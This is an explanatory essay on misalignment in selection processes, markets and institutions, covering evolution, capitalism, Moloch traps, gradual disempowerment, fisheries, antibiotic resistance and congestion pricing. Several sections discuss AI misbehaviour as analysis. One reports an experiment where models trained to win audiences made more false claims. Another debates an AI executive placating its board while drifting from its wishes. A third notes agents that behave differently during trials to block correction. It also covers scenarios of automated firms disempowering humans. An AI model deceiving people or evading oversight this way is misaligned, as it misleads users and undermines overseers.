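Several replies to the book argue that natural selection could not have made humans care about fitness. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that people had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness until recently, so selection couldn't have attached a motive to it. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a genome would also have to ensure that people grew up with such an abstract goal no matter how their parents raised them. If no genome could do that, the fact that ours doesn't is poor evidence about how hard it is to give an AI a goal.

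Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) emphasize in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection acts only on genomes, which contain nothing of what a person learns during life. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which adjusts every one of a network's internal numbers in whatever direction would have improved its output. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like bringing up a child than like natural selection. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

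Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the same difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* but draw the opposite conclusion. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That is too little space for complete instructions on faking friendship, so the simplest way for evolution to make people seem like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, so it has less need for this shortcut.

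Both accounts are plausible, and we can't choose between them by learning more facts about evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly objects that a loose analogy adds very little now that researchers can study how trained AIs behave in new situations. It does accept the weakest version of the argument, that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the selection criterion. That is very close to what remains of the argument after TechneMarke's concession.

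*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* replaces evolution with dog breeding. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose what an AI learns from. The results are fairly encouraging. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Even the second reading makes sense for dogs, because breeders are agents with targets and can want a gentle dog but fail to get one.

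The essay doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might replace people with ideal owners who had more time to play. Dogs have never had that option, so their good behaviour doesn't refute the fourth step of Soares's argument.

### Birth rates and selection today

Birth rates may seem to be the most direct evidence of what people want. Without migration, a population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each. The figure is slightly above 2 because some children die before they can have their own, and slightly more boys are born than girls. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimated that the world average had fallen from 3.3 in 1990 to about 2.3, and that more than half of all countries were below replacement. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. If it stayed there, 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren.

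Humans are still becoming more successful by Cannell's measure, because the world's population is still growing. The UN expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Falling birth rates don't by themselves show that people's aims have changed. A woman with eight children in 1800 may have wanted three and had no reliable way to stop. People today may also want more children than they have. In a 14-country survey that the UN Population Fund published in 2025, 39% of respondents said that money had kept them, or would keep them, from having as many children as they wanted. But people who want a third child and can't afford one still aren't trying to have as many as possible.

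Studies of living populations show that selection continues whatever people intend. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) gave about 109,000 Icelanders a score based on genetic variants that are more common among people with more schooling. Those with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much schooling people had. Among almost 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

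Selection has also favoured earlier births. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) found that among women who married between 1799 and 1940 on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22. They attributed much of the change to genes.

These studies show which variants were spreading and how fast, but not what people were trying to do. An Icelander who studied until she was thirty and then had one child lowered the average score slightly, but she may never have thought about her genes. The islanders who had children early were probably not thinking about theirs either. What people do when they have an easy opportunity to spread their genes is a more useful guide to whether they are trying to, so TechneMarke's point about sperm donation is better evidence than any birth rate.

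Low birth rates may eventually select for people who want more children. Suppose that 5% of a population have four children per couple, the rest have 1.5, and children always follow their parents' example and marry within their own group. The first group would make up half the population after three generations. Real inheritance is much weaker, so any change would be far slower. Cannell expects that genes for consciously trying to reproduce would spread if other drives failed too often, and TechneMarke thinks this may already be happening. Humans could therefore become less selection-misaligned without anyone intending it.

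### Drives that make life worse

On the third reading, the standard is a person's own welfare, and the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Contraception is the best-known sign that people don't pursue fitness, but it has made many people's lives much better. Other drives have made people miserable while helping them leave descendants.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares fear to a smoke detector, which people set to go off too easily because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by running from a noise, and 100 by staying when the noise is a lion. On average, running is better whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If a certain noise means a lion 2% of the time, an animal that always runs from it will run unnecessarily 98% of the time but still have higher average fitness than one that stays. This calculation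 leaves out how unpleasant terror is, unless the terror also affects reproduction.

| | Good for the person | Bad for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to increase descendants | Loving one's children | Frequent terror at harmless noises, when lions were common |
| Tends to reduce descendants | Wanted contraception | Heroin addiction |

People who complain that evolution gave them a craving for sugar or a tendency to panic are usually judging these drives by how their own lives go. Their complaint can make sense even if natural selection never had the goal of helping them. The drives they object to are sometimes working normally. Someone who panics at every creak in the house may have a fear response that works just as it did in her ancestors, and she can still reasonably want a doctor to help her get rid of the panic.

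## Whether capitalism is misaligned

Unlike a gene pool, a market contains companies with boards, budgets and plans, so "capitalism is misaligned" can mean that companies are agents with bad goals. It can also mean that profit is a poor guide to human welfare, that competition traps people in outcomes none of them wants, or that capital is itself an intelligence with its own ends. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

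### Companies with bad goals

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI built to pick strawberries that ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang (2017) answered in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that people have already built such machines and that "we just call them corporations". A company that pursues market share above all else behaves like the strawberry picker. Chiang thinks both lack insight, the ability to notice what one is doing and ask whether it is worth doing. People sometimes rethink their priorities after a personal shock, and he wants companies to rethink theirs too.

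Stross's version, from a talk in Leipzig that December, depends less on any company's character. Companies have different official aims, such as brewing beer or making electric cars, but each must bring in money or go bankrupt. He compared this to breathing, which animals must do whatever else they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a related argument by Leggett, who wrote in 2021 that where regulation is weak, the law can require a company to harm people if this benefits its shareholders.

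These claims can be literally true, since companies with working procedures can be agents. If a tobacco company's directors know that cigarettes kill people and plan to sell more, the company is misaligned with its customers by motive.

The main objection is that many companies have little choice. A bakery chain that had Chiang's moment of insight and raised its wages alone could lose customers to cheaper rivals. But a company with few rivals can afford to give up some profit, so its goals matter a great deal. Chiang's complaint is therefore stronger against Facebook and Amazon, which he named, than against a small firm with many rivals.

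### Profit and welfare

Even if every director were kind, the market would still favour profitable companies, and profit can diverge from welfare. Prices leave out externalities and give more weight to the wishes of the rich. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions; human trafficking, for example, continues because some people pay for it.

Defenders of markets reply that companies mostly make a profit by selling people things they want. Farmers, sailors and baristas get coffee to the customer, even though most of them are just earning a living. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks profit and welfare are unrelated. But it doesn't show how much the two diverge, which has to be studied one trade at a time.

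Another reply is that capitalism is very well aligned, but only with owners, or only with people who have money to spend. These two groups want different things. Suppose five people each want one loaf and would pay at most £5, £4, £3, £2 and £1 for it, and a loaf costs 50p to make. Competition between bakers pushes the price down towards 50p. At that price, all five buy a loaf, and together they gain £12.50, the difference between what the bread was worth to them and what they paid. A baker with no rivals does best by charging £3. She sells three loaves and makes £7.50 in profit, while her customers gain only £3 in total.

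So competitive markets respond to purchasing power, while a monopoly benefits its owner. A sixth person with no money gets nothing in either case, however hungry he is.

Critics can accept this reply and still object on behalf of everyone else. The reply may even be wrong about the owners, who have interests that the share price doesn't reflect. For example, a shareholder who lives next to her company's chimney benefits from its profits but also has to breathe its smoke.

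### Traps that nobody designed

In 2014, more than three years before he replied to Chiang, Scott Alexander published the essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is a god who demands child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* for what is wrong with modern civilization. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer is "Moloch", by which he means that competition alone keeps it going.

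One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each with a different owner. A farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. With all 1,000 farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If k farms have no filter, the monthly earnings are:

- a farm with a filter: 700 − k
- a farm without a filter: 1,000 − k

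If every farm has a filter, each earns $700. An owner who disconnects hers saves $300 and loses $1 to her own waste, so she gains $299 however many others have disconnected theirs. If every owner does this, each earns nothing.

Alexander thinks this happens wherever people compete for one thing and can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice win, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in roughly the same position as before, but without what they sacrificed. He lists four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that competitors often need the approval of customers or voters, who reward some of what is good for themselves.

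This is a strong complaint because it doesn't depend on an outsider's standard. The fish farmers are worse off by their own.

However, the same kind of trap makes bread cheap. Two bakers would both earn more if they both charged £3, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so they end up with a lower price than either wanted. Their customers benefit from that price, and an agreement between the bakers not to undercut each other would be a cartel. A trap is therefore a fault only if it still looks bad after we count everyone it affects. The trap that pollutes the lake is probably a fault by this test, because hardly anyone gains from dirty water.

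### Training language models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

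The audience was 20 characters played by another language model, GPT-4o mini. For each training item, a model wrote two messages, and every character commented on both and chose one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In the simpler method, it learned to write the message that most characters had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. In the other, it also learned to predict the characters' comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked messages from before and after training for false claims and other problems.

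These are the results for the models that also learned from comments:

| Job | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
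| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The campaign statements also contained more populist language, and more posts encouraged unsafe behaviour. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

Some of the increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute ones. Qwen's false posts almost tripled, yet more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. Llama's increase in sales amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024. (The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is, because for sales and elections it pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another.)

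The table also shows that success and dishonesty didn't always increase together. Qwen's false sales claims rose by 40%, but it won hardly any more customers. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Training a model on its own messages may make it less careful with facts even if nobody selects the persuasive ones. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this.

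El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So the persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people, but this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

The experiment does show how selection by an audience can go wrong when the audience sees only the message. A character choosing between two pitches could not check what the watch case was made of, so an invented detail could only help. Real customers can return the case, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere next time, and El and Zou note that such claims may break American consumer law. The experiment included none of these checks. Readers of social media posts rarely have them either, so the results probably apply more to the market for attention than to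 the market for watch cases.

The researchers kept whichever message won and trained the models on it. The models didn't have to give up honesty to stay in business, so despite the paper's title, nobody in the experiment was in a trap like the fish farmers'. The results are better evidence that a criterion like sales can diverge from what people want than that competition forces people to do things they regret.

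### Capital as an intelligence

Alexander uses Moloch as a figure of speech, but the British philosopher Nick Land meant his account of capitalism more literally. His 1993 essay *Machinic Desire* describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources.

Without the time travel, Land's argument is roughly as follows. People begin by using money and machines to get what they want. Companies that put their profits into better machines outgrow those that don't, so more and more of the economy goes into making production faster and cleverer. Improving production eventually becomes the goal, and human wants matter only as far as they help it along. Land mostly wrote about this with enthusiasm, though critics of capitalism might find it alarming.

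Nothing in a market holds the goal he describes. Statisticians calculate the total amount of capital afterwards, but no part of the market compares that total with a desired level and acts on the difference, as even a thermostat does with temperature. If he were right, capitalism could be misaligned in the full sense, as an agent whose goals conflict with ours.

The economy also doesn't behave much like a system whose goal is to accumulate capital. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, consumer spending has stayed at around 70% of US GDP. Land could reply that, for now, capital needs healthy workers and keen customers. But he could say the same if the figure were 40% or 90%, so the supposed goal doesn't help predict the level of consumer spending.

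His argument contains a sound observation. Wealth tends to move towards people who spend less of it, as Blume and Easley's models show, and this may gradually favour owners who want only more wealth. But this happens because of what individual owners do, so it doesn't require capital to be an intelligence.

### A process that runs whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to explain such pressures without personifying them. He begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and the group still gets there if the person in front changes. Critch calls this process robust because small disturbances don't stop it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who carries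 out which step. He notes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to drop out.

His main example is a story about a "production web". Software companies develop AI tools that can manage a business. Companies that use them make better deals more quickly, so the rest have to adopt them or fall behind. Automated companies in construction, raw materials and utilities start trading with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove any harm in court, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, and everyone dies.

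Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. The ending is always the same. Critch explains this by a control loop: competition removes slow producers and keeps fast ones, whichever jobs go first. (He also chose the endings, of course, so the stories illustrate robustness but can't establish it.)

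He doesn't call these processes agents because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it helps. For readers who insist on the term, he sketches a definition in which an agent can be a process that runs across several other agents and keeps working when someone interferes with one of them, but he advises against using it here. He wants people to look for causes beyond the usual agents, such as companies, governments and AIs, and adding competition to that list would defeat the purpose. He compares agent and process descriptions to the chemistry and biology of one body, which don't contradict each other. He also doesn't think all such processes are harmful.

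The restaurant walk and the production web are both optimizers in the broad sense, since each reliably moves toward a particular result. Unlike the walkers, nobody in the production web wants the result it moves toward.

### If every company serves its shareholders

Paul Christiano, who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, replied to Critch by asking where the harm comes from. He supposed that each company's AI serves its shareholders. Competition may push companies to produce and invest as much as they can, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. Eventually the shareholders will want to spend them, and their AIs will help. The shareholders also want to breathe, so their AIs would work hard to get them oxygen if it ran short. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

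Critch answered with the example of a board that regularly meets its automated chief executive to check that the executive is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never reach an agreement. For Critch, alignment is a matter of degree and small losses compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically 0. Christiano was unconvinced. He said that an executive that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of a misaligned AI.

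They also disagreed about how much respecting human wishes disadvantages a company. Christiano thought the disadvantage was very small. Suppose the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, that person's share of the economy will have fallen by only about a third by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large. (Christiano roughly estimated a half.) Critch feared that people who wanted to keep their influence would find it easiest to copy or invest in companies that pursued only power. Christiano asked why those companies would be better at gaining influence, and Critch never gave an answer that satisfied him.

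I think Christiano wins the argument about the production web, a scenario in which even the shareholders die. But his question also applies to markets run entirely by people, where harm can occur even if every company serves its shareholders perfectly.

Externalities are the most familiar way for markets to be misaligned. Suppose a bakery's smoke does £500 of damage a month to its neighbours, and a filter would cost £200 a month. The neighbours could pay the bakery £300 a month to use one, and everyone would be better off. If they don't, perhaps because there are too many of them to organize, the damage continues because no agreement was made. But if the smoke does only £150 of damage, the neighbours won't pay £200 to get rid of it, so the damage continues however well everyone bargains. People who aren't born yet can't bargain over damage that will affect them.

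People who own nothing can also be harmed. Suppose someone has no shares, no money and no work to sell. Unless the shareholders care about him, a company that serves them has no reason to feed him, because he has nothing to offer in return. He can go hungry even when every company serves its owners and people make every deal that would benefit both sides.

Failed coordination, as on the lake, is different because the owners themselves lose. An agreement would help them all, but they haven't made one or can't enforce it. Critch's idea explains why such agreements are hard to keep. If one farmer refuses to disconnect her filter, another will disconnect his.

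Some harm therefore remains even if every agent does what its owner wants and nobody has missed a deal that would benefit everyone. It falls on people whom the owners neither need nor care about, and on people who can't pay enough to prevent it. This harm comes from how wealth and rights are distributed, and we can explain it without assuming that the market has goals.

### Economies that no longer need people

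As long as most people can work, relatively few have nothing to sell. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his co-authors ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply. They define "alignment" as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or together, and apply the term to AIs, economies, states and cultures. They don't claim that any of these systems is ethical or just. By this definition, an economy can become less aligned even if nobody's motives change.

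Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two ways people keep such systems aligned: explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without people. They think the implicit way may matter more, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

For over a century, about 60% of the United States' GDP has gone to pay for labour. Workers spend their wages, so companies have to make what workers want. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator has to keep his security forces reasonably content. Cultures depend on people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AIs did the work, paid the taxes, policed the streets and spread the ideas, all these limits on companies, states and cultures would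 weaken.

The authors also doubt that one system could fix the problems in another. If AI took people's jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on income from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Their best evidence comes from states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the idea that a state's dependence on its citizens matters, but it doesn't show that responsiveness always disappears when that dependence does. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

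*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the scenario still requires misaligned AIs. If people stop earning wages, some will still own the companies, land and computers, and receive the income. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people who ran the leading states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and would be few enough to make a deal. The essay's rough guess is that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

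The essay also gives its strongest version of the scenario, in which AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and about 20 leading companies compete to sell them. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who see the problem use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This is possible, but it depends on AIs that don't tell people the truth. According to the essay, such a halfway state is unlikely to last, because millions of capable AIs would be working on alignment, and they would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be badly misaligned.

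A further objection is that losing influence needn't be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AIs might make better decisions for them. This is awkward for Kulveit and his co-authors because, under their definition of alignment, a society in which AIs decided everything and gave people what they wanted would count as well aligned, except to the extent that people want to decide things for themselves.

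The objection about ownership is a convincing reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who aren't owners. According to the essay, the scenario is more convincing if a small elite stays in charge. Even if the AIs are aligned with their owners, most people would lose out if the owners no longer needed anyone else's work and chose not to share.

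## How selection processes and agents respond to correction

If a small group of wealthy owners learned that a government planned to tax them, they might move their money abroad or fund the opposition's campaign. Bacteria can't anticipate an antibiotic, but they often become resistant because the ones that survive it reproduce. Correction can fail because of planning in the first case and selection in the second, so the two cases need different remedies.

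### Three ways to redirect selection

People can redirect a selection process by changing its criterion, its supply of variants or the strength of selection. Animal breeders have a short formula in which all three play a part:

R = h² × S

S is the gap between the average of the animals that breed and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that gap that their offspring keep, and R is the resulting change in the average. For example, suppose the fish that survive to breed are 10 mm shorter than average and the heritability of length is 0.3. The next generation will then be 3 mm shorter. (That is a realistic figure: Salinas, Perez and colleagues (2012), in *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection*, cite an average of 0.31 for traits such as age at maturity.)

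A rule that spares large fish changes the criterion and makes S positive. A lighter harvest weakens selection and brings S closer to zero. If the fish had no inherited differences, h² would be zero, and no harvest could change their offspring.

Markets have no formula this neat, but people can intervene in them in the same ways. A tax on smoke makes clean ovens more profitable, and simpler rules for opening a shop bring in new ways of baking. Cheap loans to struggling firms weaken selection by keeping badly run bakeries open longer. Bakeries still need profits to survive and fish lineages still need descendants, but people have changed which bakeries make a profit and which fish reproduce.

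### Bacteria on a giant plate

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) filled a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide with bands of nutrient jelly. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic, and the next four toward the center contained 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose of trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing. They put bacteria in the outermost bands and photographed the dish at intervals.

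The bacteria spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. Then a mutant that could grow at that dose appeared along the edge, and its descendants spread into the next band. This happened at each step. After 10 days bacteria covered the strongest band, and samples from it could withstand 10,000 times as much of the drug as their ancestors. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, it took 12 days and resistance rose 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment with ampicillin that had a similar result within 9 days.

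Baym and colleagues also made plates on which the drug-free band lay right next to the strongest one. A few partly resistant mutants appeared near the boundary, where some of the drug had seeped across, but their descendants got no further. The bacteria got through when the researchers added a band with a moderate dose in between, because partly resistant mutants could multiply there and some of their many descendants then mutated again. When the middle band was very strong, it held the bacteria back.

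The plate also showed how little foresight this process involves. Many ciprofloxacin-resistant mutants grew poorly, and further mutations behind the advancing edge restored their growth. Some of these later mutants were more resistant than the bacteria at the edge, but they were stuck behind relatives that had used up the food. When the researchers moved three of these mutants ahead of the edge, the mutants grew where the leading bacteria could not. An agent in charge of the advance would have sent them forward, but selection favoured whichever adequate mutant was closest to the next band.

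Baym and colleagues' plate experiment suggests that doctors should worry about partly resistant bacteria, although the plate wasn't designed to imitate a patient and can't be used to set doses. Doctors can make full resistance much rarer by using two drugs at once. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in a hundred million resists each drug. About ten cells will survive either drug alone. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, the chance that even one cell survives both is about one in ten million. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together. The calculation underestimates the risk if a single mutation protects against both drugs, and some of the mutations on the plate were in genes that help bacteria withstand many different toxins.

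### Fishing that shrinks the fish

Many fisheries have a minimum legal size, so that young fish can breed before anyone catches them. The rule also gives small adults a better chance of surviving than large ones. In an experiment published in 2002, David Conover and Stephan Munch of Stony Brook University tested what this kind of selection does over several generations.

One experiment used six captive populations of Atlantic silverside, a small marine fish. In each generation, researchers removed 90% of the fish after 190 days and bred from the rest. They removed the largest fish from two populations, the smallest from two others, and a random 90% from the last two.

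In Conover and Munch's experiment, taking the largest fish gave the heaviest catch at first. But after four generations, according to Scientific American's *Study Questions Wisdom of Harvesting Only the Largest Fish*, the total catch from the tanks that lost their smallest fish was twice as heavy as the catch from the tanks that lost their largest. Growth rate is partly inherited, and taking the largest fish had left the slow growers to breed. In Stony Brook University's *A Fish Eye View of Management Through an Evolutionary Lens* (2002), Conover warns that well-meant plans can seem to maximize the catch but have the opposite effect once the fish evolve.

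The damage from harvesting large fish was slow to reverse after the harvest stopped. *Reversing Human Impacts on Fish Evolution* (Tibbetts, 2009) reports that the populations that had lost their largest fish could hardly produce enough young for a sixth generation, so after five generations the researchers switched to removing fish at random. Body size recovered only partly over the next five generations, and the researchers estimated that a full recovery would take about 12 generations. For commercial species, with generations of 3 to 7 years, that would be roughly 36 to 84 years.

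Other traits recovered unevenly. Salinas and colleagues found that the survival of newly hatched fish had returned to normal, but differences in the number of vertebrae had not shrunk. They suggest that the traits most closely tied to reproduction and early survival recover best because natural selection continues to act on them after the selective fishing stops.

Not every species responds so strongly. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* describes zebrafish whose early growth hardly changed after researchers removed the larger fish for five generations. This may be partly because they removed only 75% each time. If size follows a bell curve, the survivors of a 75% harvest are on average 1.27 standard deviations smaller than the whole population, compared with 1.75 for a 90% harvest. In *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection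 on body size*, medaka fish responded to selection for large size but not for small size. In the wild, it is also difficult to separate evolution from the effects of food and temperature.

Conover recommends two remedies. A "slot limit" changes the selection criterion by allowing people to catch only medium-sized fish, so those that grow quickly through the dangerous sizes survive and lay many eggs. No-fishing reserves protect the supply of variants, including the fast growers that fishing removes elsewhere.

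### Charging drivers in Stockholm

Traffic can be an optimizer, though it isn't strictly a selection process. A city can redirect it by changing what each choice costs. Stockholm tried a cruder version of the toll on Pigou's two roads. From January to July 2006, it charged drivers 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on weekdays during the day.

Officials wanted Stockholm's congestion charge to cut traffic across the toll ring by 10% to 15%. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that traffic fell by more than 20%. On the main roads, the time drivers lost to congestion fell by a third in the morning rush and by half in the afternoon. The city then switched the charge off for a year before bringing it back, which gave researchers an unusually good test of its effect.

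| Period | Charge in force? | Traffic across the ring, compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| January–July 2006 | Yes | 21.0% lower |
| August 2006–August 2007 | No | 5–10% lower |
| Rest of 2007 | Yes | 18.7% lower |
| 2008 | Yes | 18.1% lower |
| 2011 | Yes | 20.5% lower |
| 2013 | Yes | 22.1% lower |

Traffic rebounded as soon as the trial ended, though not completely, perhaps because some people had formed new habits. When the charge came back, traffic fell again and stayed down even though the population grew and inflation reduced the charge in real terms, so drivers seem to have become more sensitive to it. Börjesson estimates in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that a 1% increase in the cost of a trip reduced traffic by 0.87% in 2006 and by 1.24% in 2014. Roadworks may explain some of the difference, because they also made driving less attractive.

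The effect was smaller in Gothenburg, where traffic fell by about 12% when a charge began in 2013, and drivers became less sensitive to the charge over the next year. Börjesson suggests that people in Gothenburg had fewer alternatives, since the city is less dense and fewer of them used public transport. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) found that New York's charge, which began in January 2025, raised speeds in the charged area by 11%. Traffic also moved faster on many roads outside it.

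The Stockholm scheme's early exemption for "green" cars shows how a criterion can miss its target. The city defined these as cars that could run on something other than petrol or diesel. Their share rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, partly because of the exemption. But an ethanol car qualified even if its owner always filled it with petrol, so the exemption strongly encouraged people to buy qualifying cars without encouraging them to use the cleaner fuel.

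Many drivers also had no reason to avoid the charge because their employers paid it. About 37% of the passenger cars that crossed the ring belonged to companies. After the city raised the rush-hour charge by 75% in 2016, rush-hour traffic fell by 12% for private cars but rose by 4% for company cars.

### Opponents who can plan

The bacteria adapted only after they reached the drug, and the fish adapted only after the researchers had removed most of each generation. But an agent can model the people trying to correct it and act before they do, so it may prevent the correction or make it look unnecessary.

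This affects how much people can learn from a trial. A pending decision about whether to continue an experiment doesn't change how a fish population evolves, but an agent that wants to influence the decision may behave differently until the trial is over. Stockholm's drivers are agents, and those who hated the charge could in theory have kept driving to sabotage the trial. But each of them would have paid the charge without noticeably changing the result. An organization that could share the cost among its members would have had a better chance of making the trial fail.

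Opponents of the charge did organize politically, and called for a referendum because they expected to win it. The vote came after the trial, though, when people had already seen the shorter queues, so 53% voted to keep the charge. But neighbouring municipalities objected so strongly to a charge on the busy Essinge bypass that the city left the road free, and it stayed free until 2016.

Firms can do this too, and often have more money at stake. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Governments can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products and fix prices. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation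 in 1938.

An industry can get a rule passed or kept even when the rule costs the public more than the industry gains. Suppose a town lets no new bakery open unless the existing ones agree. Ten bakeries each gain £5,000 a year from higher prices, and 25,000 households each pay £3 more, so the bakers gain £50,000 and the households lose £75,000. The rule can still survive because a baker will spend an evening at a council meeting to defend £5,000 a year, while hardly anyone will do so to save £3.

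Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers who used trucks wanted high ones. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where more farms had trucks and where rail journeys were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, which one would expect even without lobbying.

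Later events don't fit the theory so well. In 1978 Congress began to remove controls on airlines, although most of the large airlines had at first opposed this. In 1980 it loosened trucking rules against the wishes of the industry's main association and its largest union. By then Sam Peltzman had proposed a broader version of the theory, in which politicians weigh an industry's support against consumers' votes, so neither side gets everything it wants.

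Evidence about the people involved is also mixed. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator, and found that the revenue they brought in fell by about 24% when that senator left office. Clients were evidently paying for connections, though this doesn't prove that the connections changed any law. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Those who left for private practice had generally been tougher on the companies they took to court, perhaps to show off their skills. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been trying to please future employers, although some groups of lawyers did fit that explanation.

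Firms in a market can resist regulation strategically even though the market itself has no plan. Selection by profit can add to that resistance. If lobbying is profitable, the firms that do it well will grow, and a bakery whose owner thinks lobbying is shameful may lose business to one whose owner doesn't. Persuading the second owner to stop would then help only until another firm started lobbying.

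### Finding the source of a bad outcome

Asking what would happen if other people took over, if the reward changed, or if someone announced a correction in advance can help diagnose a bad outcome. If the outcome would persist with different people, as in Critch's agent-agnostic processes, the selection criterion is more likely to be the cause than the people are. If someone resists the correction before it takes effect, at least one agent is involved.

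| Likely source | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | New people produce the same result; the result changes when the reward does; nobody tries to block the correction | Change the criterion, the variants or the strength of selection, and then measure the target again |
| An agent's goals | The result follows one person or company from place to place; it continues when it no longer pays; someone hides information or works against the correction | Persuade or replace the agent, limit its power, and check its work with information it doesn't control |
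| Both | Many competitors do the same harmful thing, and they act together to keep the rule that rewards it | Change the criterion, and protect whoever sets and enforces it from the firms it affects |

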